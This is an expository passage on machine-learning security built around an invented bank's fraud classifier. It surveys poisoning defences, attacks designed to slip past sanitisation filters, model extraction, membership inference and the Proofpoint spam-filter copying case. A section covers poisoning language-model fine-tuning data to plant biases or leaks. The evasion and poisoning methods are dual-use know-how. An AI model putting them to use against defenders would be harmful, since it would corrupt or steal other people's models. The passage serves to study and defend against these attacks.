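If the defender has some records that are known to be clean, the filter can learn what is "normal" from those instead of from poisoned data. Koh and colleagues point out that a defender with plenty of trusted data could train the classifier on that alone. The method is therefore useful only if a small trusted set is enough for the filter.

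Most existing methods need more than a handful of verified clean images. Han and colleagues list defences that require 100 or 1,000, and one that by default uses 20% of the training data, or 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. The clean set must also contain almost no poisoned images. Earlier research that they cite tested five such defences and found that all of them failed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. One did worse than guessing when a single image among 100 was poisoned. People can't reliably find these images by inspection, since professional inspectors missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had subtle changes and correct labels.

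By a rough calculation, if 1% of the images are poisoned and inspectors miss 86% of the poisoned ones, a random set of 20 approved images has about a 16% chance of containing at least one poisoned image. The chance rises to about 58% for 100 images, and a set of 1,000 almost certainly contains one.

SAGE needs only 22 verified examples on CIFAR-10, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. It uses a network trained on a different set of images to measure the similarity sim(i, j) between each unverified image i and each verified image j. It then calculates

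p_i = Σ_j exp(τ · sim(i, j)) g_j / Σ_j exp(τ · sim(i, j)),

where g_j is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and τ controls how much the closest examples count. This is a weighted share of poisoned examples, and SAGE removes the image if it is at least 0.5. Since there are ten times as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the poisoned examples need on average at least ten times the weight. Nothing is trained on the 22 examples, so the method can't overfit to them.

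Han and colleagues tested SAGE against three attacks without triggers, each with 500 poisoned images. It found at least 480 of them on average and held the attacks' success rate to 5% or less, while removing 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean. SAGE was less effective against four backdoor attacks, cutting success rates of 90% to 94% to between 13% and 46%. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set with 200 classes, it found only about half of the poisoned images, but this still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

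The spread of the verified clean examples across classes mattered more than their number. In a separate comparison, SAGE removed about 200 clean images when these examples covered every class equally, and 1,500 to 2,200 when they were a random sample. With the random sample, it also needed about five confirmed poisoned images instead of two.

Banks already collect both kinds of example, from late fraud reports and from investigators' calls to cardholders. But investigators mostly call about payments that already look suspicious, so the payments confirmed as genuine would be a lopsided sample. SAGE discarded the most clean data when its sample was lopsided in this way. The bank would also need a good measure of similarity between payments. Han and colleagues tested only images, did not try putting poisoned examples in the clean set, and left attacks designed against SAGE to future work. An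 attacker could, for example, make the poisoned records less alike.

### Agreement between several rankings

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, start from what an attack needs in order to work. A small set of poisoned records can redirect a model only if those records push it in the same direction, and this often leaves a repeated pattern in the data. Their method filters collections of images with captions. It calculates six features for each pair, such as how often a phrase in the caption recurs elsewhere, and whether similar images have similar captions. It turns the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place the pair in their top 10%:

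a_i = number of rankings v in which r_v(i) ≥ 0.9,

where r_v(i) is the pair's percentile in ranking v.

TraceGuard uses these counts to decide how much data to remove, so the defender does not have to choose a percentage in advance. It looks for a cut-off between consistently high counts and low ones, then adjusts the selection using rare phrases that the suspicious captions share. When one attack made up 20% of the data, its success rate was 97.6% after a fixed 5% was removed, compared with 4.0% under TraceGuard.

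Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones, compared with 46.9% and 23.0% for the next-best filter. In 13 of the 19, the attack then succeeded at most 1% of the time. In one case, however, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned pairs, but the rest were enough for the attack to succeed 94% of the time.

The filter also removed 5% to 10% of collections that contained no poison, and 20% of a clean collection drawn from several sources. One attack escaped it at all four tested poisoning rates below 5%, and attackers who varied their wording sometimes evaded it. Payments have no captions, so a bank would need different features, and it would also have to deal with subscriptions and other honest payments that repeat the same amount at the same shop every month.

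### Certified bounds

All of this evidence comes from particular attacks, and a cleverer one may exist. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated a limit on the damage that any attack could do to the model's average performance. Suppose the filter permits only records in a fixed set F, and the attacker can add a fraction ε to the honest data D. The average loss of the trained model is then at most about

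min_w [ L̄(w; D) + ε · max_{(x, y) ∈ F} ℓ(w; x, y) ],

where L̄ is the average loss on honest records and ℓ is the loss on one record.

For any one model w, the attacker does the most damage by adding as many copies as possible of the most damaging record that F permits. The expression in brackets is the total loss in that case. The trained model has the lowest total loss of any model, so its total can't exceed this figure for any w, and its loss on the honest records alone can't exceed its total. For example, if some model has an average loss of 0.03 on honest records and a loss of at most 2 on any permitted record, an attacker who adds 3% more records can't push the trained model's loss on honest records above 0.03 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.09.

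The bound is approximate because it assumes that the training set is large enough for its loss to match the loss on new data, and that the filter does not remove honest records that matter. The guarantee also requires a convex loss, where training reliably finds the best model. It covers support vector machines, which Steinhardt and colleagues tested, and logistic regression, but not neural networks or tree ensembles. Calculating the bound requires clean data, so the researchers recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

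They first gave the two centre-based filters the true class centres. On two image datasets, the certified error rates were at most 7% and 10% even with 30% poisoned data, and no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%. On film reviews, their attack raised the error from 12% to 23% with only 3% poisoned data. The reviews have nearly 90,000 features, most of them irrelevant, so an attacker has many ways to build a harmful record that stays close to the centre.

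Even a 4% limit on the error rate would be little use to a bank, because approving every payment produces an error rate of only 0.2%. A thief could get a whole category of fraud approved without coming near the limit. A useful certificate would have to cover missed fraud separately.

The guarantee is weaker when the bank has to estimate the centres from poisoned data, as it would in practice. In the ten-payment example, the one poisoned payment moved the genuine centre from (2, 2) to (3, 3). Four copies of it move the centre to (4.67, 4.67). The poisoned payments are then 4.7 from the centre and the honest payment at (1, 1) is 5.2 away, so the filter drops the honest payment.

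Steinhardt and colleagues found the same effect on one of the image datasets, handwritten 1s and 7s. With 30% poisoned data, the error rate reached 40% when the filters used estimated centres, ten times the worst error rate with the true centres. At 5% or less, the poisoned records could not move the centres far enough to make the dataset unsafe. At the invented bank, an attacker would need about 300,000 payments to add 30% to the genuine class, but only 600 false disputes to add 30% to the fraud class.

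## Poisoned data that passes the filters

An attacker who can add only a few per cent to the training set can't drag the class centres far enough to ruin a filter. The alternative is to leave the filter alone and add records that pass it. The case for data sanitisation assumes that such records would be harmless, and it has three premises:

1. Poisoned records that resemble honest ones cannot change the model much.
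2. Records that do change the model must therefore look unusual.
3. An anomaly detector fitted to the honest and poisoned records together will flag the unusual ones.

Koh and colleagues tested this reasoning by building three attacks and trying them against the five filters described above. Each attack sharply raised the error rate of a spam classifier, whichever filter was in use.

### Small pushes in the same direction

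A single ordinary-looking record has very little effect. Honest records mostly cancel out because they scatter in all directions around their centre, but an attacker can put every poisoned record on the same side, so their effects add up.

Suppose a record has d independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical honest record is then about √d from the centre of its class, so a poisoned record at that distance passes a filter based on distance. If poisoned records make up a share ε of the class and all lie in the same direction, they move the class average by

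ε√d.

With 3% poison, the shift is 0.16 standard deviations for 30 features and 2.1 for the 5,116 word counts in Koh and colleagues' spam data. Real features are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest why data with many features is easier to poison.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that, for simple bell-shaped data, a linear model can resist poisoning without any filter if the classes are far apart, the records in each class vary little, and the attacker has few kinds of record to choose from. Card payments only partly meet these conditions. They have far fewer features than emails, which limits the attacker's choice of records, but many frauds look just like genuine purchases, so the classes overlap.

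### Tight groups look normal

A poisoned record can be far from every clean record and still get a low anomaly score if other poisoned records surround it. Grouping poisoned records this way defeats three of the five filters, each for a different reason.

- Six identical records each have five neighbours at distance zero, so they pass the nearest-neighbour filter however far the group is from everything else.
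- The subspace filter measures variation by a sum of squares. One record 10 units out in an odd direction adds 100 to the sum for that direction, while 50 such records add 5,000. With enough of them, the filter counts the direction as one of the normal ones.
- The loss filter's preliminary model gains little by fitting one false label, but fitting 50 identical ones reduces its total error 50 times as much. Once it fits them, their loss is low.

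The third premise fails here because the detector has learned from the poisoned data. Detectors that look for anomalies have also performed poorly on images with subtle changes. Han and colleagues cite a test of five methods for selecting clean images, in which none was precise enough and several did worse than random selection under at least one attack.

### Two distinct records can be enough

Koh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker can bunch the poisoned records together without weakening the attack. Suppose the defender discards every record outside a fixed permitted set, then trains a support vector machine or a logistic regression to the lowest possible regularised loss. Suppose also that the permitted records in each class form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two permitted records is also permitted. Then, for any model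 that an attacker can produce with m poisoned records, the attacker can produce the same model with at most m records that are all copies of two distinct records, one in each class.

The support vector machine shows why. It ignores records that it classifies correctly by a comfortable margin. Every other record x, with label y equal to 1 or −1, pushes the model's weights by an amount proportional to yx, and only the total push affects the result. Two such records with the same label, at (2, 6) and (6, 2), therefore have the same effect as two copies of their average, (4, 4). The filter permits the average because the region it accepts is convex. Averaging all the poisoned records in each class this way leaves one location per class.

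The theorem may require fractional copies of a record, and it assumes a fixed filter, whereas a real defender fits the filter to data that includes the poison. Koh and colleagues argue that refitting tends to help a concentrated attack. The records that a nearest-neighbour filter accepts do not form a convex set, but tight groups pass it anyway. More classes require more distinct records, up to 90 for a support vector machine with ten classes. The theorem does not cover neural networks or tree models.

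### When the attacker can predict the filter

Tight groups do not fool the two filters based on class centres, because 3% poison hardly moves the centres. But this stability lets the attacker calculate in advance which records will pass. The attacker then solves the usual poisoning problem with one more condition:

max_P L(w*; D_test), with P ⊆ F and |P| = εn,

where w* is the model trained on D ∪ P, and L is its loss on the test records D_test. An exact solution is out of reach, so Koh and colleagues developed three approximations.

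The influence attack moves the poisoned records step by step in the direction that most increases the model's error. After each step, it moves any record that has left F back to the nearest permitted point. It is slow because each step requires estimating how the retrained model would change.

The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions in optimisation, starts by choosing a bad model for the defender to learn. The attacker trains this decoy, w_d, on the clean data plus copies of some test records with their labels reversed, so it does badly on new records but still fits the clean data fairly well. The attacker then looks for poisoned records that satisfy

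Σ_D ∇ℓ(w_d; x, y) + Σ_P ∇ℓ(w_d; x, y) = 0.

Leaving aside regularisation, this is the condition for the decoy to have the lowest loss on the combined data, so the defender's training will find it.

The min-max attack repeatedly adds the permitted record with the highest loss under the current model, choosing only from records with a low loss under the decoy. As the model moves towards the decoy, the loss on the poisoned records falls, so the loss filter does not remove them. The earlier attack that the loss filter largely stopped was a version of this one without the decoy.

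### What 3% poison did

Koh and colleagues ran every attack against each filter separately, with 3% poisoned data and the filter removing 5% of each class. The table gives the error rate under whichever filter worked best.

| Attack | Spam | Film reviews | Time to reach 17% error on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
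| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

For the spam filter, 3% poison is about 124 messages. A version of the influence attack that kept recalculating the filter's limits raised the error rate to 13% with only 1% poison, or about 41 messages.

The attacks were much less effective on images. The same version of the influence attack raised the error rate from 1% to 8% on pictures of dogs and fish, and had almost no effect on handwritten 1s and 7s, where the classes are easy to separate. These results fit Suya and colleagues' explanation.

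Of the five filters, only the one based on distance to the class centre was essential. The attacks would have worked equally well without the nearest-neighbour and subspace filters. Koh and colleagues designed the attacks to pass every filter, but did not test all five together.

An attacker who controls 3% of the data can add 21 percentage points to the error rate because training minimises a smooth loss with no upper limit, so a few badly misclassified records can outweigh many clean ones. If training directly minimised the number of mistakes, which is too hard to compute, an attacker who controlled a share ε of the data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error rate on the training set, or 3.1 points for a share of 3%.

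### Why stronger regularisation can backfire

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights, here (λ/2)‖w‖², to the training loss. The penalty limits how much any one record can change the model, so it looks like a natural defence against poisoning.

Koh and colleagues designed their spam attacks for a defender using a penalty of λ = 0.09, then varied the defender's λ from 0.009 to 0.9. Against the distance filter, the error rate generally rose with the penalty. A model with a weak penalty can fit the poisoned records as exceptions and still fit the honest ones, but a strong penalty prevents it from fitting both well, so it gets more of the honest records wrong. With the weakest penalty, the influence attack produced an error rate below 10%, though the min-max attack still produced 22%. Results were more mixed against the loss filter, which sometimes caught more poison when the penalty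 was stronger.

*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) is more favourable to regularisation. It reports that the penalty reduces the effect of poisoning when the defender sets its strength using a small trusted dataset, and that tests with a fixed strength overstate how vulnerable models are. A bank with some verified payments could therefore tune the penalty on them, but raising it as a general precaution might make the effect of poisoning worse.

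### What a defender could reply

Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which is arguably too much. When the defender used a different loss function than the attacker expected, or stopped training after one pass through the data, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage from all three attacks, but the attacks stayed effective against the other four filters. Access to the test data is more realistic if the attacker only cares about certain cases, since a thief knows which frauds they plan to commit.

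Keeping the filter secret does not help much. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a Lending Club loan. Their attacker knew the data and the model but not the defence, and chose poisoned records to maximise

α · damage − (1 − α) · detectability.

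Poisoned records are hard to detect when they lie about one standard deviation from the clean model's predictions, where many honest records also lie. When the attacker put most of the weight on stealth (α = 0.1), most of the defences left the model less accurate than it was with no defence. In a simple example, a filter that keeps the records the model fits best removed several honest records and none of the poisoned ones. However, stealthier poison did less damage to begin with, and the attacker could add far more of it than a card thief could.

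Some attackers need no access to the model. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack on malware detectors that learn from the verdicts of antivirus programs. Small changes to a file can reverse those verdicts while hardly altering the features the detector uses. The attack produced wrong labels from every antivirus-based source tested, for both malicious and harmless programs.

A second objection is that Koh and colleagues' models were linear. This limits the theorem and the fastest attacks, which rely on training always finding the single best model. Koh and colleagues accept that poison designed for a neural network might fail if training started from different random weights. But this does not make neural networks safe. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked them, the defences generally did worse on the loan data than they had with linear models. There is less evidence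 for tree models, but the Milan experiments included random forests and XGBoost, and filtering did not reliably help in those experiments.

Finally, a defender could delete exact duplicates, but an attacker can easily evade this by adding a little random noise to each copy while keeping the copies close together. In the spam attack, the poisoned messages already differed slightly because word counts have to be whole numbers. At a bank, the rule might also delete legitimate payments that look identical once reduced to a few features.

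Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, argue more broadly that an attacker can use any filter's measure of anomaly to design records that score as normal. They propose a form of adversarial training instead. At each step, the defender poisons some records to make the model misclassify others, then trains the model to classify both correctly. They report that, on image models, this method withstood attacks designed to defeat it.

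Their argument against filters depends on the attacker being able to control whatever the filter measures. A filter that uses a stolen card's history is harder to get past because the attacker can't change that history, which is also why aggregated features make evasion harder.

### Filters on language-model training data

Companies often adapt language models using examples from many outside contributors, and people usually can't check them all. Two studies from 2026 tested whether automatic filters can find poisoned examples.

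In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 5,040 honest examples with 100 poisoned ones meant to make the trained model reveal other people's contributed questions. They ran each of three anomaly detectors on the questions, the answers and both together, and asked a language model to judge each example. The best of these ten set-ups found 39% of the poisoned examples, but 63% of the examples it flagged were honest. Five set-ups found none of the poison, which was hard to spot because it consisted of sensible questions and answers on the right subject.

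In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to ordinary questions. They then deleted every answer that seemed to hint at the subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour that subject.

No filter in the main comparison caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which the filters wrongly flagged clean data. This was true even when the filter was a language model that was told exactly how the attack worked. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, which look for traces of poisoning inside a network, did not stop the attack either. Having another model reword every answer often weakened the effect but did not reliably remove it. A classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped one attack out of four.

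Filters do not always fail on such data. The judge that knew the attack caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, and TraceGuard removed nearly all the poison in most of its tests on captioned images. In Draganov and colleagues' main experiments, every training example was poisoned, so a filter had no clean examples to compare them with. When they mixed in clean examples, the attack's effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, so an attacker who contributed only a small part would have had less influence. Against the basic attack, questioning the finished model directly worked better than filtering its training data. A judge noticed something wrong in every test, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model, but this method worked much less well on models with a backdoor.

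A bank can learn little from the detection rates, since there are far more ways to hide a signal in text than in a payment with a few dozen features. The preparation of the poison is more relevant, because the researchers filtered it first and used only what passed, much as unreported frauds reach a bank's training set only after passing the live classifier.

In other ways, a thief is much worse off than these attackers. At the invented bank, a thief would have to make 30,000 payments to add 3% poison, and the bank assigns the labels. But a thief doesn't need to raise the overall error rate. Koh and colleagues note that an attack on one chosen case needs much less control over the training data, and that their influence and KKT attacks can do this without modification. In the earlier example of 50 similar payments, 24 unreported frauds were enough.

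### Slow poisoning across retrainings

The earliest sanitisation method relied on attacks affecting only short stretches of the training period. An attacker can evade it by adding a little poison before each retraining. Each new model and filter then treats slightly more extreme records as normal, so the next batch of poison can be more extreme too.

How far this can go depends on how much of the relevant data the attacker supplies. Suppose a filter keeps payments up to an amount r above the current average m, and the bank replaces the old records at each retraining. Honest payments average h, and the attacker supplies a share p of the records, all exactly at the limit. The next average is

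m′ = (1 − p)h + p(m + r),

and after many rounds it settles at

m = h + pr/(1 − p).

If h = €60 and r = €100, the limit starts at €160. If the attacker supplies 5% of the records, the average never rises above about €65, because the honest payments keep it low. If the attacker supplies 80%, the average approaches €460, and the limit passes €400, the price of the phone, after five retrainings.

Slow poisoning is therefore a poor way to shift a model trained on a million payments. It could work on a small group of records that the attacker dominates, such as one account's recent history, as in the Milan experiments.

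*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested gradual poisoning on an anomaly detector for industrial control systems, adding new poison to the existing data before each retraining. The paper presents such detectors as robust. Keeping old data slows this kind of attack because the attacker has to outweigh all the honest records the defender has kept.

Attackers can also exploit the rule for choosing new training data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a malware classifier whose owner retrains it on the files least like the existing data. This helps the classifier keep up with new malware, but it also lets an attacker get a file into the training set by making it unusual. Their attacker knew 10% of the original data and added a trigger to harmless programs, which analysts correctly labelled harmless. On one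 dataset, 100 of these files made the retrained classifier label 87% to 100% of malware carrying the trigger as harmless.

To escape human inspection, the malware also had to stay out of the 500 files that a separate drift detector ranked as most unusual. In the experiment, which covered only one retraining, adding more poison sometimes made the whole attack less successful, because the retrained drift detector placed files with the trigger further from ordinary harmless ones.

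Retraining on an attacker's records can help or hurt the attacker, depending on how the records are labelled. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes an experiment in which another classifier labels disguised malware before it enters the training set. The result is adversarial training if that classifier labels every sample correctly, and the strongest possible poisoning if it labels every sample harmless. Similarly, a thief's test purchases could strengthen or weaken a bank's next model, depending on how many of them cardholders report before the bank retrains.

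A bank that compares each new model only with the previous one may miss a gradual change. In the example with 80% poison, the limit rises by €269 over five retrainings, but never by more than €80 in one retraining. Testing every new model on the same set of confirmed frauds would make the total change easier to see. Old frauds become a poor guide to new ones, so the bank would still have to add recent, carefully checked cases to the set.

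## Copying a model or exposing its training data through its responses

Some attackers only want to learn from a classifier's decisions, not change them through evasion or poisoning. Each response depends on the model's weights, which depend on the training data, so an attacker who collects enough responses can sometimes infer the weights or the data.

### What each attack takes

Model extraction produces a copy of the model that responds in the same way. Membership inference reveals whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. Model inversion reveals the typical content of records. The attacker picks a class, such as "fraud", and searches for the input that the model assigns to that class most confidently.

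Suppose an attacker can query the invented bank's classifier. They could use extraction to build a copy that scores payments on their own laptop, or membership inference to find out whether the bank had trained the classifier on Anna's purchase of a €400 phone on 3 May. Inversion might show them that night-time phone purchases look typical of fraud, but not who made any of them.

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) treats an employee's theft of the model file as a separate attack from extraction, because extraction needs only the model's responses.

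In distillation, an engineer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, usually to get a model that is cheaper to run. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) describes distillation as the basis of some extraction attacks. The training can be identical, but extraction is done without the owner's permission. A bank may distil its own model, or one whose owner has licensed it for that purpose.

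### Solving for the weights

The easiest model to copy is a logistic regression that returns its scores. Take one with two features and the score

σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The weights are 2 and −1 and the intercept b is 0.5, but the attacker doesn't know these values. The attacker submits three inputs and converts each score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). This undoes σ and leaves the weighted sum.

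| Input | Score | Log-odds | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b |

The first row gives b = 0.5. Subtracting b from the other two rows gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, so the attacker has recovered the model exactly and can score any input without querying the model again. The scores in the table are rounded to three decimals, but they still give all three parameters to within 0.01.

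A logistic regression with d features has d + 1 unknown parameters, so d + 1 queries that return a confidence score are enough to copy it, however much data the owner trained it on. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method to copy logistic regressions trained on a range of public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. At the prices Google then charged for predictions, an attack would have cost less than ten cents.

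Neural networks also produce equations, but these have more unknowns and cannot be solved directly. For networks with 20 hidden units, Tramèr and colleagues needed 5,410 queries on average to reach more than 99.9% agreement. A decision tree produces no equations, because every input that ends in the same leaf gets the same score. The researchers therefore used the score to identify the leaf. They changed one feature at a time, repeatedly halving the search range, to find the values at which the score jumped, which are the tree's cut-offs. Copying a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves took 1,722 queries, or 1,150 when the service accepted inputs with missing features.

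Explanations can reveal even more than scores. Suppose a lender uses the model above, approves applicants who score 0.5 or more, and tells rejected applicants the smallest change that would have got them approved. An applicant at (0, 2) is rejected, and the nearest point on the approval boundary is (0.6, 1.7). The change is 0.6 in the first feature and −0.3 in the second, the same 2 to −1 ratio as the weights. The attacker also knows one point on the boundary, so a single explained rejection is enough to copy every decision the model makes.

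Real explanations are usually less exact, and they may measure the size of a change differently. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes recent upper limits on how many such queries an attacker needs against a linear model. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) applies the same idea to decision trees and random forests, using data that includes records of loan applicants and credit card customers. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, this method often recovers a tree exactly with orders of magnitude fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' method.

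### Training a surrogate on the answers

If the attacker can't solve for the model, or sees only its decisions, they can train a surrogate:

1. Collect or invent inputs like those the target normally receives.
2. Submit some of them and record the answers.
3. Train a surrogate, using the answers as labels.
4. Find inputs that the surrogate is unsure about, submit those, and retrain.

The attacker repeats the last step until the queries run out. This step saves queries by choosing inputs with a surrogate score near 0.5, which help to locate the boundary. The target will probably approve any input that the surrogate confidently approves, so querying it reveals little. Tramèr and colleagues used this method to copy linear models from their decisions alone, and reached more than 99% agreement after 827 queries on average, about twenty times as many as they needed when the models returned scores.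 An older method, which searches for the boundary along each feature in turn, took about 2,050 queries.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tested what else affects copying when the attacker sees only the classifier's decisions. They copied three image classifiers, varying the number of queries and the kind of images. The table shows how often the surrogate gave the same answer as one of the targets, which was 93.6% accurate.

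| Attacker's images | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the target's own dataset | 82.5% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| Similar images from another dataset | 71.5% | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Made by an image generator | 66.3% | 73.4% | 77.3% |

An attack using 1,000 queries with suitable images worked better than one using 45,000 with artificial images. When the attacker had 10,000 queries and artificial images, choosing inputs the surrogate was uncertain about raised its agreement with the target by 3 to 5 percentage points. With 1,000 queries, this method raised agreement for two of the three targets and lowered it for the third, probably because a surrogate trained on so few answers is a poor guide to which inputs would be informative.

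Testing on artificial data also led the attacker to overestimate how closely the surrogate matched the target. After 45,000 queries, the two agreed on 93% of held-out artificial images but only 77% of real ones. An attacker who tested a surrogate fraud detector on made-up payments could be overconfident for the same reason.

Real data is useful to an attacker even without labels. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) gave an attacker a large set of unlabelled images and access to a target model that returned scores. Training with the unlabelled images produced a copy that was 88% accurate from 250 queries, while training without them produced one that was 86.5% accurate from 4,000. A leaked batch of payments could therefore save a fraudster many queries, even if the payments aren't labelled as fraudulent or legitimate.

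### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy's accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly, and its fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, including when the target is wrong. Jagielski and colleagues connect these measures to different motives. Someone who wants to sell a cheaper version of the service needs accuracy and would rather avoid the original's mistakes, while someone who plans to evade the original needs fidelity because they hope to exploit those mistakes.

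Mistakes are the hardest part of a model to copy, which is a problem for the second kind of attacker. When Oliynyk and colleagues gave surrogates the same design as their targets and 45,000 images from the original dataset, the surrogates reproduced 95% to 98% of the targets' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of their mistakes. One reason is that training involves chance, such as the random weights a network starts from. Jagielski and colleagues found that even a copy trained on the target's exact training data agreed with the target on only about 93% of ordinary test images, and on 67% of images altered to fool the target.

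They avoided this problem for networks with one hidden layer by calculating the weights directly, but the method needs the network's raw outputs at very high numerical precision. They also proved that copying some networks exactly would take an impractical number of queries.

Overall fidelity, like accuracy, is a poor measure when fraud is rare. A surrogate that approved every payment would agree with the invented bank's classifier 99.3% of the time but would not help a thief. A more useful measure is how often the two agree on the kinds of payment a thief might try, especially those near the threshold.

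### Membership inference

Training reduces a model's loss on the records it learns from, and a flexible model partly memorises them, so it tends to be more confident about them than about similar new records. The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a fixed limit. Vassilev and colleagues describe a common version that uses the average training loss as the limit.

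Suppose the limit is 0.10 and the attacker has records of two similar frauds. The bank trained on the first, which scores 0.97 and so has a loss of −ln(0.97), or 0.03. The customer reported the second after training, and it scores 0.75, a loss of 0.29. The attack correctly classifies the first as a training record and the second as new.

A routine €30 supermarket payment that was not in the training data might have a fraud score of 0.01. Its loss under the label "genuine" is then −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, and the attack wrongly identifies it as a training record because of such a low loss. Most genuine payments are about this easy to classify, so the method would make many of these errors at a bank.

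Better attacks account for how easy each record is to classify. In one, LiRA, the attacker trains several models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target's answer fits better. The supermarket payment would score about 0.01 in both groups, so the attacker would know that the target's score is not evidence either way. If the first fraud scored about 0.97 in models trained with it and 0.75 in the others, the target's 0.97 would be good evidence that the bank had used it. The attacker needs data similar to the bank's to train these models. Vassilev and colleagues also mention attacks that work when the target returns only decisions.

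For most payments, such a leak would reveal little. The attacker must already have the record, including the aggregated features that the bank computed, and would learn only that the bank had trained on it. This might confirm that someone is a customer. The harm is greater if being in the dataset is sensitive. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease. The equivalent at a bank would be a model trained only on people who had fallen for scams or missed loan repayments. A criminal who could confirm that someone had fallen for a scam might try another on them.

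### Model inversion

Inversion searches for the input

x* = argmax_x f_c(x),

where f_c(x) is the model's score for class c. Tramèr and colleagues describe an earlier attack on a face-recognition model in which this produced recognisable faces. It worked because each class was a single person, so the most typical member of the class looked like that person.

The class "fraud" contains payments from thousands of people, so inversion would at best produce a composite. In the logistic model above, it would return the largest allowed x₁ and the smallest allowed x₂, which reflect the model's weights but reveal nothing about any customer. Vassilev and colleagues also note that inversion produces representatives of a class and cannot directly reconstruct the training data. A thief might find it more useful to search for the most typical "genuine" payment, which is a good starting point for evasion.

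Extracting a model first can greatly reduce the number of queries needed for inversion. Recovering all 40 faces in a face-recognition model's training set by querying the model directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues instead copied the model with 41,216 queries and ran the inversion on the copy, which produced faces that looked the same as those recovered from the original model.

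Some models leak training records because they store them. Kernel logistic regression, for example, scores an input by comparing it with stored records. When Tramèr and colleagues extracted a model that stored 20 images of handwritten digits, the copy revealed recognisable versions of those images.

### The mail filter that published its scores

In 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers of the security firm Silent Break Security copied part of a spam filter sold by Proofpoint. Their *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019) describes their code as stealing sets of scored emails and using them to create a copy-cat model. Their work led to an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, *CVE-2019-20634*.

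The filter was vulnerable because it wrote its scores into each email's headers, the technical lines that most readers never see. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that when someone wrote to an address that did not exist, some customers' mail servers returned the message with these headers still attached. The sender could then read the score and try another message.

PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* describes how the researchers used the scores to copy the filter. They chose a score that usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer emails, and trained a neural network to predict it from the words in a message. They then searched the copy for influential words. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were associated with high scores, and "software", "99" and "unsub" with low ones. They used these findings to write malicious emails that scored well on the real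 filter and passed it.

An attacker can test thousands of wordings on such a copy without the mail provider noticing and send only those that work best, though some that get past the copy will not get past the original.

Proofpoint considered the problem minor and rated its severity 3.7 out of 10. According to the company, the copied score was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block spam, and the spam rules changed every five minutes. Most customers also ran a second system that adjusted its scoring for each recipient, so an email that scored well on the first might still have failed the second. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to non-existent addresses before it reached their own servers, and let them remove the scores from the headers.

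### One card per query

Pearce and Landers could send test emails for almost nothing and controlled every word the model scored. A card thief sees only approvals and declines, and may lose a card with each query. Tramèr and colleagues needed 827 queries to copy an average linear model, which would be 41% of the fraud attempts the invented bank sees in a million payments.

Even that figure assumes that the attacker can set every feature. Tramèr and colleagues also tested linear models whose owner converts the raw input into features before scoring it. The retraining method worked about as well as before, but the conversion was simple and depended only on the input. A bank also uses the card's history, which the attacker cannot see or choose.

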